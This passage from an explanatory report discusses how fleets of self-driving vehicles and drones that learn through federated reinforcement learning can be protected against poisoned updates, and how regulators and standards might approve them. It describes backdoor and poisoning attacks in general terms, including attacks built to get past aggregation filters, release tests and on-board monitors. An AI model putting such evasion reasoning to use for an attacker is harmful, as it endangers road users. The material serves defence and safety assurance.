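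Vehicles should also accept only policies with a valid digital signature from the operator. If the operator keeps the signing key away from the training server and signs a policy only after testing it, an intruder on the server can't alter the tested version unnoticed. As with signed updates, a valid signature doesn't show that the policy is safe. Each release needs a version number so that an attacker can't send vehicles an old, flawed policy that still has a valid signature. To return to an earlier policy, the operator signs it again under a new number.

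Each vehicle should keep a trusted earlier policy on board so it can switch back without a connection, preferably while parked. The next section covers the legal duties operators may have when they update a vehicle's software.

### Removing a malicious agent's influence

Excluding a malicious agent stops new damage but leaves its past contributions in the policy. The server can't simply subtract them, because honest agents have since learned from the altered policy. Suppose the policy brakes at the best strength, 3.0, until a malicious update lowers it to 2.0. Honest updates then bring it back to 2.9. If the server cancels the malicious update by adding 1.0, the cars will brake at 3.9, which is much too hard.

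The most reliable remedy is to go back to a policy from before the attack and train again without the malicious agent. For this, the operator needs to know:

- which agents were malicious;
- when each of them began to send harmful updates;
- which saved policy is older than the first of those updates.

Keeping a record of each update and its sender helps with all three. For a policy the size of the one in Liang and colleagues' model cars, 1,000 updates from each of 1,000 agents would take up about 330 gigabytes, which is practical to store. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from keeping such a record. Retraining also takes more work in FRL than with labelled data. Phones can reuse their old photographs, but vehicles may have to drive again to collect new data, because their recordings since the attack come from a poisoned policy.

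Federated unlearning tries to remove the effects of harmful updates without fully retraining the model. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) store only the malicious participants' recent updates. They use these and a substitute dataset to compute new updates that cancel the harmful changes, then continue training with honest participants. On three standard datasets, the model recovered about as well as it did with retraining, in far fewer rounds, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) instead remove selected connections from the neural network, which needs no cooperation from the malicious participants.

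Neither method has a published test on FRL in this form. An operator would need a trusted simulator in place of the substitute dataset, and would have to check that removing connections doesn't also remove a rarely used skill, such as braking on ice. Both methods also require the operator to identify the attackers first. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and Ma, 2025) shows that any attackers the operator missed can send updates designed to keep the model poisoned during the clean-up. It also proposes a robust method that withstood this attack in the paper's tests. An operator who retrains a fleet's policy after an attack therefore still needs robust aggregation, and should test the recovered policy as thoroughly as a new one.

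## The evidence needed to approve a learning fleet

A manufacturer must convince an approval authority that its self-driving cars are safe before selling them in Europe or Japan. For cars that learn by FRL, this should include showing that a few compromised cars can't ruin the policy for the rest. Engineers can show this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New UN rules on automated driving require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

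The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company claims that its car stops for broken-down lorries, and its evidence is 1,000 successful stops on a test track. The company has to argue that the track is enough like the roads where the car will drive, and that customers will get the software it tested. The second point is hard to establish in FRL because the policy changes with every merge.

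### A safety case for 1,000 vans

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery vans that learn by FRL, and claims that no group of ten or fewer compromised vans can make the shared policy unsafe. It has to define "unsafe", for instance as a higher crash rate than careful human drivers have on the same roads. It also needs these five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
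| At most ten vans are malicious | A separate key in each van, security tests | Protection against one flaw that all vans share |
| Ten vans have bounded influence on the policy | Proofs for robust aggregation, certified voting | Proofs that limit crashes when vans' surroundings differ |
| The released policy has passed its tests | Simulation, track and road trials | A reliable way to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
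| The van limits dangerous actions | Proofs and tests of on-board monitors | Protection when the sensors miss an obstacle |
| The fleet recovers quickly | Staged release, signed earlier versions | Tests of recovery from poisoning in FRL |

Researchers usually assume the first sub-claim. A company would have to defend it, which is difficult when all its vans run the same software.

Certified voting gives the most direct evidence that malicious vans have bounded influence. With 21 groups of 47 or 48 vans, ten malicious vans can't change any action that all the groups would otherwise agree on, but each van would have to run 21 policies. Neither this guarantee nor the proofs for robust aggregation put an upper bound on the crash rate.

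The sub-claim that the fleet's actions are limited may be the easiest to defend, since an on-board monitor doesn't depend on the policy being good. The company must also show that federated updates can't alter the monitor or the perception software it relies on. Fast recovery is less useful on its own, because it can shorten an attack but can't prevent the first crash.

An attacker can look for a single attack that defeats the filter, the release tests and the on-board monitor. A backdoor, for example, might need only small updates, have a trigger too rare for the tests, and steer the van towards an obstacle that its sensors detect poorly. If each defence failed one time in ten, multiplying the failure rates would suggest that only one attack in 1,000 succeeds, but the true rate could be higher because the failures may not be independent. None of the FRL experiments described earlier tested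 all three defences together against an attack designed to defeat them all.

### Regulation 155 and cyberattacks

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which is in force, sets cybersecurity rules for cars, lorries, buses, trailers and some smaller vehicles, but not for drones. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cybersecurity across the company. It must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type, including its interactions with external systems, which would cover a training server. The approval authority tests a sample of the defences and must refuse approval if the assessment is inadequate.

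The regulation doesn't mention machine learning, poisoning or federated training, but several threats on its list are relevant:

- staff who abuse their access to a server;
- falsified driving data, such as speed or direction;
- tampering with the information a sensor collects;
- software that someone corrupts before an update, "although the update process is intact".

The last item fits a poisoned policy well. The listed remedy for threats to the update process is secure update procedures, but these would deliver a poisoned policy just as reliably as a good one. The list also includes Sybil attacks, in which one attacker pretends to be many vehicles. In the listed attack, the fake vehicles create false traffic on the road, whereas in FRL they would send policy updates.

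The listed remedies also do more to protect vehicles from the messages they receive than to protect servers from what vehicles send. A vehicle must check that incoming messages are authentic and unaltered. The server remedies cover dishonest staff, intruders, outages and data leaks, but not harmful content from a genuine vehicle. The regulation does suggest comparing data from different sources to catch manipulated sensor readings, but an FRL server has no raw recordings to compare.

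This doesn't exempt manufacturers from dealing with poisoning. They must also assess relevant risks that aren't on the list, and find another remedy where the listed one is insufficient. An authority could therefore demand evidence about poisoning today, although the regulation doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

Manufacturers must also keep monitoring vehicles after sale, provide data for investigating attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. Secure aggregation would make an investigation harder by hiding individual updates, but the regulation also requires monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers. A company that uses secure aggregation would have to explain how it could still trace an attack.

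Another difficulty is that the authority approves vehicle types, while a federated policy can connect several. If two manufacturers train one policy together, a flaw in one company's vans can endanger the other's cars. The car maker must consider that risk, but the regulation gives it no power to inspect the vans.

### Regulation 156 and software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates, to keep a record of the software in approved vehicles, and to check whether each update affects anything the authority has approved. If an update does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. INCIBE-CERT's *Vehicles Cybersecurity Regulations 2024 Guide* (2024), a Spanish guide to both regulations, has a separate part on the additional requirements for over-the-air updates.

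Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This doesn't protect against poisoning, because a poisoned policy can install without failing. The regulation also has no rules on how a company trains a policy or merges updates from its fleet. It can still help after an attack, because the records it requires should show which vehicles received the bad version.

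### The UN rules on automated driving

UN News (2026) reported in June that countries had adopted common rules for automated driving, set out in two texts. Regulation No. 185 will be binding on countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country can decide whether to use. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it was not yet in force in December 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

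The rules cover systems that can do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. They don't cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, so a federated policy that only controls following distance might not need this kind of safety case. Manufacturers must have an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life. They must also show that their virtual tests are credible, which is important for FRL because nearly all its evidence comes from simulation. Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report significant safety events.

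NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice inviting public comments, lists the draft's main provisions, which do not include poisoning or federated training. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a working group expects to draft at least two rounds of amendments, with the final proposals due by January 2029.

The EU and China have their own rules. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, already cover safety management, virtual testing and reporting from vehicles in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard requires an automated car to stop itself safely under certain conditions, such as when a person fails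 to take over. This would support the sub-claim about limited actions, provided that the stopping function doesn't depend on the shared policy.

### Technical standards and aviation

Standards give engineers more detail than regulations do, and authorities can use them to judge a company's work. Regulation 155 lists ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of what an authority's staff should know.

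| Document | What it covers | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life | Continued monitoring and reassessment, with no special process for learning |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a shadow | Monitoring in use, with fixes for newly found hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of machine learning and other AI in road vehicles | Continued checks during operation |
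| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Updates to the safety case when the product or the evidence changes |
| EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning | Learned systems in aviation | Limited to models that stay fixed in operation |
| FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety | Plans for assuring AI in aviation | Treats AI that keeps learning as a separate problem |

None of these documents sets requirements for merging updates from vehicles that may be malicious. ISO/SAE 21434 gives a company a method for finding such a threat and rating its risk, and the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that Regulation 155 maps closely to it. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks. Late braking on ice therefore belongs under ISO 21448 if honest agents had little experience there, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if a malicious agent taught the cars to brake late. Engineers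 who see only the late braking may not know the cause, so the teams working under the two standards need to investigate together.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the driving policy, but apparently not a neural network on the server that checks for suspicious updates. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the specification's scope excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. A company could still use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference for that network if no other guidance exists.

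UL 4600 is the closest fit for the vans' safety case. It lists many topics the case must address and calls for the company to track safety indicators while the vans are in use, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

EASA, the European regulator for aircraft and drones, asks applicants to consider security threats specific to machine learning, which would include poisoned training data. But its 2024 guidance concentrates on other kinds of learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The roadmap from the US regulator, the FAA, distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that keeps learning in operation, but sets no requirements that a drone maker could meet to gain approval.

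### An approved version and a changing policy

Approval usually applies to a particular version of a system. Liang and colleagues' model cars merged their policies every two minutes. At that rate they would produce 720 versions a day, and the cars would replace each version before an authority had finished examining it.

Official guidance and industry practice both favour fixed versions. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that an AI update not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. According to a document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field, and retraining creates a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment.

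The word "significantly" leaves a loophole for backdoors, which hardly change average behaviour. A company that skipped full tests for small changes would be most likely to skip them for a change that added a backdoor.

Motoring groups have also opposed learning on the road. Krid (2021), in slides for the motoring federation FIA, states that self-learning functions should not be allowed in operation. In *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), FIA prefers supervised learning and calls this position conservative. Taken literally, that preference would rule out reinforcement learning even if all training took place before release. OICA, which represents car makers, questioned the preference but agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs its own approval.

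FRL is easier to regulate in one respect than cars that each learn alone, because a federated fleet can have a single policy for an authority to test, where 100,000 cars learning separately would end up with 100,000. To keep a single policy, the cars must calculate updates without applying them to their own driving. Otherwise each car's policy changes between merges, as it did in Liang and colleagues' fleet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a speaker at a UN working party named continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the whole fleet, as an issue for regulators to address. The meeting postponed discussion of his proposal until May 2021 for lack of time.

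Even a fixed policy varies its actions while collecting training experience, so the approval would have to cover every action the car might take.

### Freezing each release

The simplest solution is to separate learning from driving. Vehicles on the road use a frozen policy while a new one trains. The company then stops the training, tests the new policy and submits it for approval if necessary. In 2023, regulators discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised it for showing good practice in testing and freezing software before deployment.

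Freezing the policy makes the safety case much easier to follow, because every test result applies to the version in the vehicles. It also gives the company time to examine the updates behind a new policy. But vehicles wait longer for improvements, including fixes for dangerous behaviour.

Fewer releases also give an attacker fewer chances. Suppose the attacker tries to poison every release, the tests miss 2 per cent of poisoned policies, and the results for different releases are independent. With four releases a year, the chance that at least one poisoned policy gets through is

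1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078

or about 8 per cent. With daily releases it is over 99.9 per cent. To keep the yearly risk at 8 per cent with daily releases, the tests could miss only about one poisoned policy in 4,500.

Four releases a year are not necessarily safe. A poisoned policy that gets through stays in use for three months unless the company notices, while a daily release might replace it the next day. But frequent releases help only if the next policy is likely to be clean, which is doubtful when the attacker is still in the fleet.

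### Approving the change process

An authority could instead approve a company's process for changing its policy, and let it release new versions without asking each time. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows this for some medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

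A plan for a fleet could fix the aggregation rule, the tests that every version must pass, and the results that would force the company to withdraw a version. The plan would work best if it also limited what the policy can learn. For example, a car might learn to adjust its headway in normal traffic between 1.2 and 2 seconds, but not to change its emergency braking. At 25 metres per second, the gap would vary from 30 to 50 metres. Before approval, the company could test the whole range and the fastest permitted change between gaps. A poisoned update could still make the car less comfortable or waste road space, but it couldn't take the car outside the tested range.

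The plan would be much harder to justify for a policy that controls all braking and steering. Such a policy can have tens of thousands of parameters, and limiting how much each can change doesn't limit what the car does, so approval would depend on the tests in the plan. A malicious agent receives every released policy and can learn over time which changes pass, so the company would need hidden tests that it replaces regularly.

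Advance approval could also slow down the defence. SecApp, for example, works only with a suitable multiplier. If an authority had approved one value and someone then found an attack that defeats it, the company would need permission to change the multiplier. A plan should therefore let the company stop training or return to an earlier policy at once, even if a new filter has to wait for approval.

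Authorities may not be ready to judge such a plan. UNECE's *AI*, a 2025 proposal for a working group, warns that they lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions. DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a statement by the UK transport ministry, points out that several UN regulations require a safety assessment, but there is no UN framework for assessing AI. Frozen policies have this problem too, but an authority can at least test the finished product. It gives up that check if it approves a process that it can't evaluate.

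On current evidence, freezing and retesting is a better choice than advance approval for braking and steering. Advance approval is reasonable for narrow adjustments whose full range a company can test.

### Assuring a swarm as a team

Testing each drone separately may not show whether a swarm is safe. Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that assurance should focus on the team's coordination. Each drone acts on what it observes and on what it believes the others will do. An attacker can make these beliefs diverge through small changes to observations or messages, each of which looks plausible to the drone that receives it.

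Suppose two drones approach the same narrow gap. An attacker has led each to believe that the other will wait, so both go ahead. Neither drone is faulty, and each would pass a test in which its belief was true. The failure appears only when someone tests them together. Imani and Lan expect attackers to choose moments when drones hand over tasks or change plans, because a small disagreement then has the greatest effect. They also warn that drones that learn from the outcome may reinforce the false beliefs. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments.

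FRL is another reason to assess the whole team, because its members share the same policy and therefore the same weaknesses. If ten drones each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission, the chance that five or more failed together would be about one in 40 million. If they all carried the same backdoor and its trigger affected the whole swarm on 1 per cent of missions, the chance would be one in 100. Tests of a single drone would show a 1 per cent failure rate in both cases.

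One objection is that nobody can test every situation a team might meet. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and the outcome can depend on the positions, state estimates and radio links of all ten. The team also changes when a drone breaks down or a new one joins, and a safety case for ten drones doesn't automatically apply to nine. The company would need to state which team sizes and communication failures its evidence covers.

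Rules for individual drones can also provide some team guarantees without testing every combination. If each drone has its own block of airspace and a verified monitor keeps it there, no two drones can collide, whatever their policies do. Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor works and the blocks never overlap. But the proof fails if an attacker falsifies a drone's position or captures a drone and disables its monitor. It also doesn't show that the team can finish its mission, since every drone could stay in its block while a search area goes unsearched.

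A regulator may also object that it needs to know who is responsible for a failure. A manufacturer can take responsibility for one model of drone, but a swarm may combine models from several companies and run software that another company trained. Somebody would have to take responsibility for the combination, most plausibly the operator, who decides which drones fly together and which policy they run.
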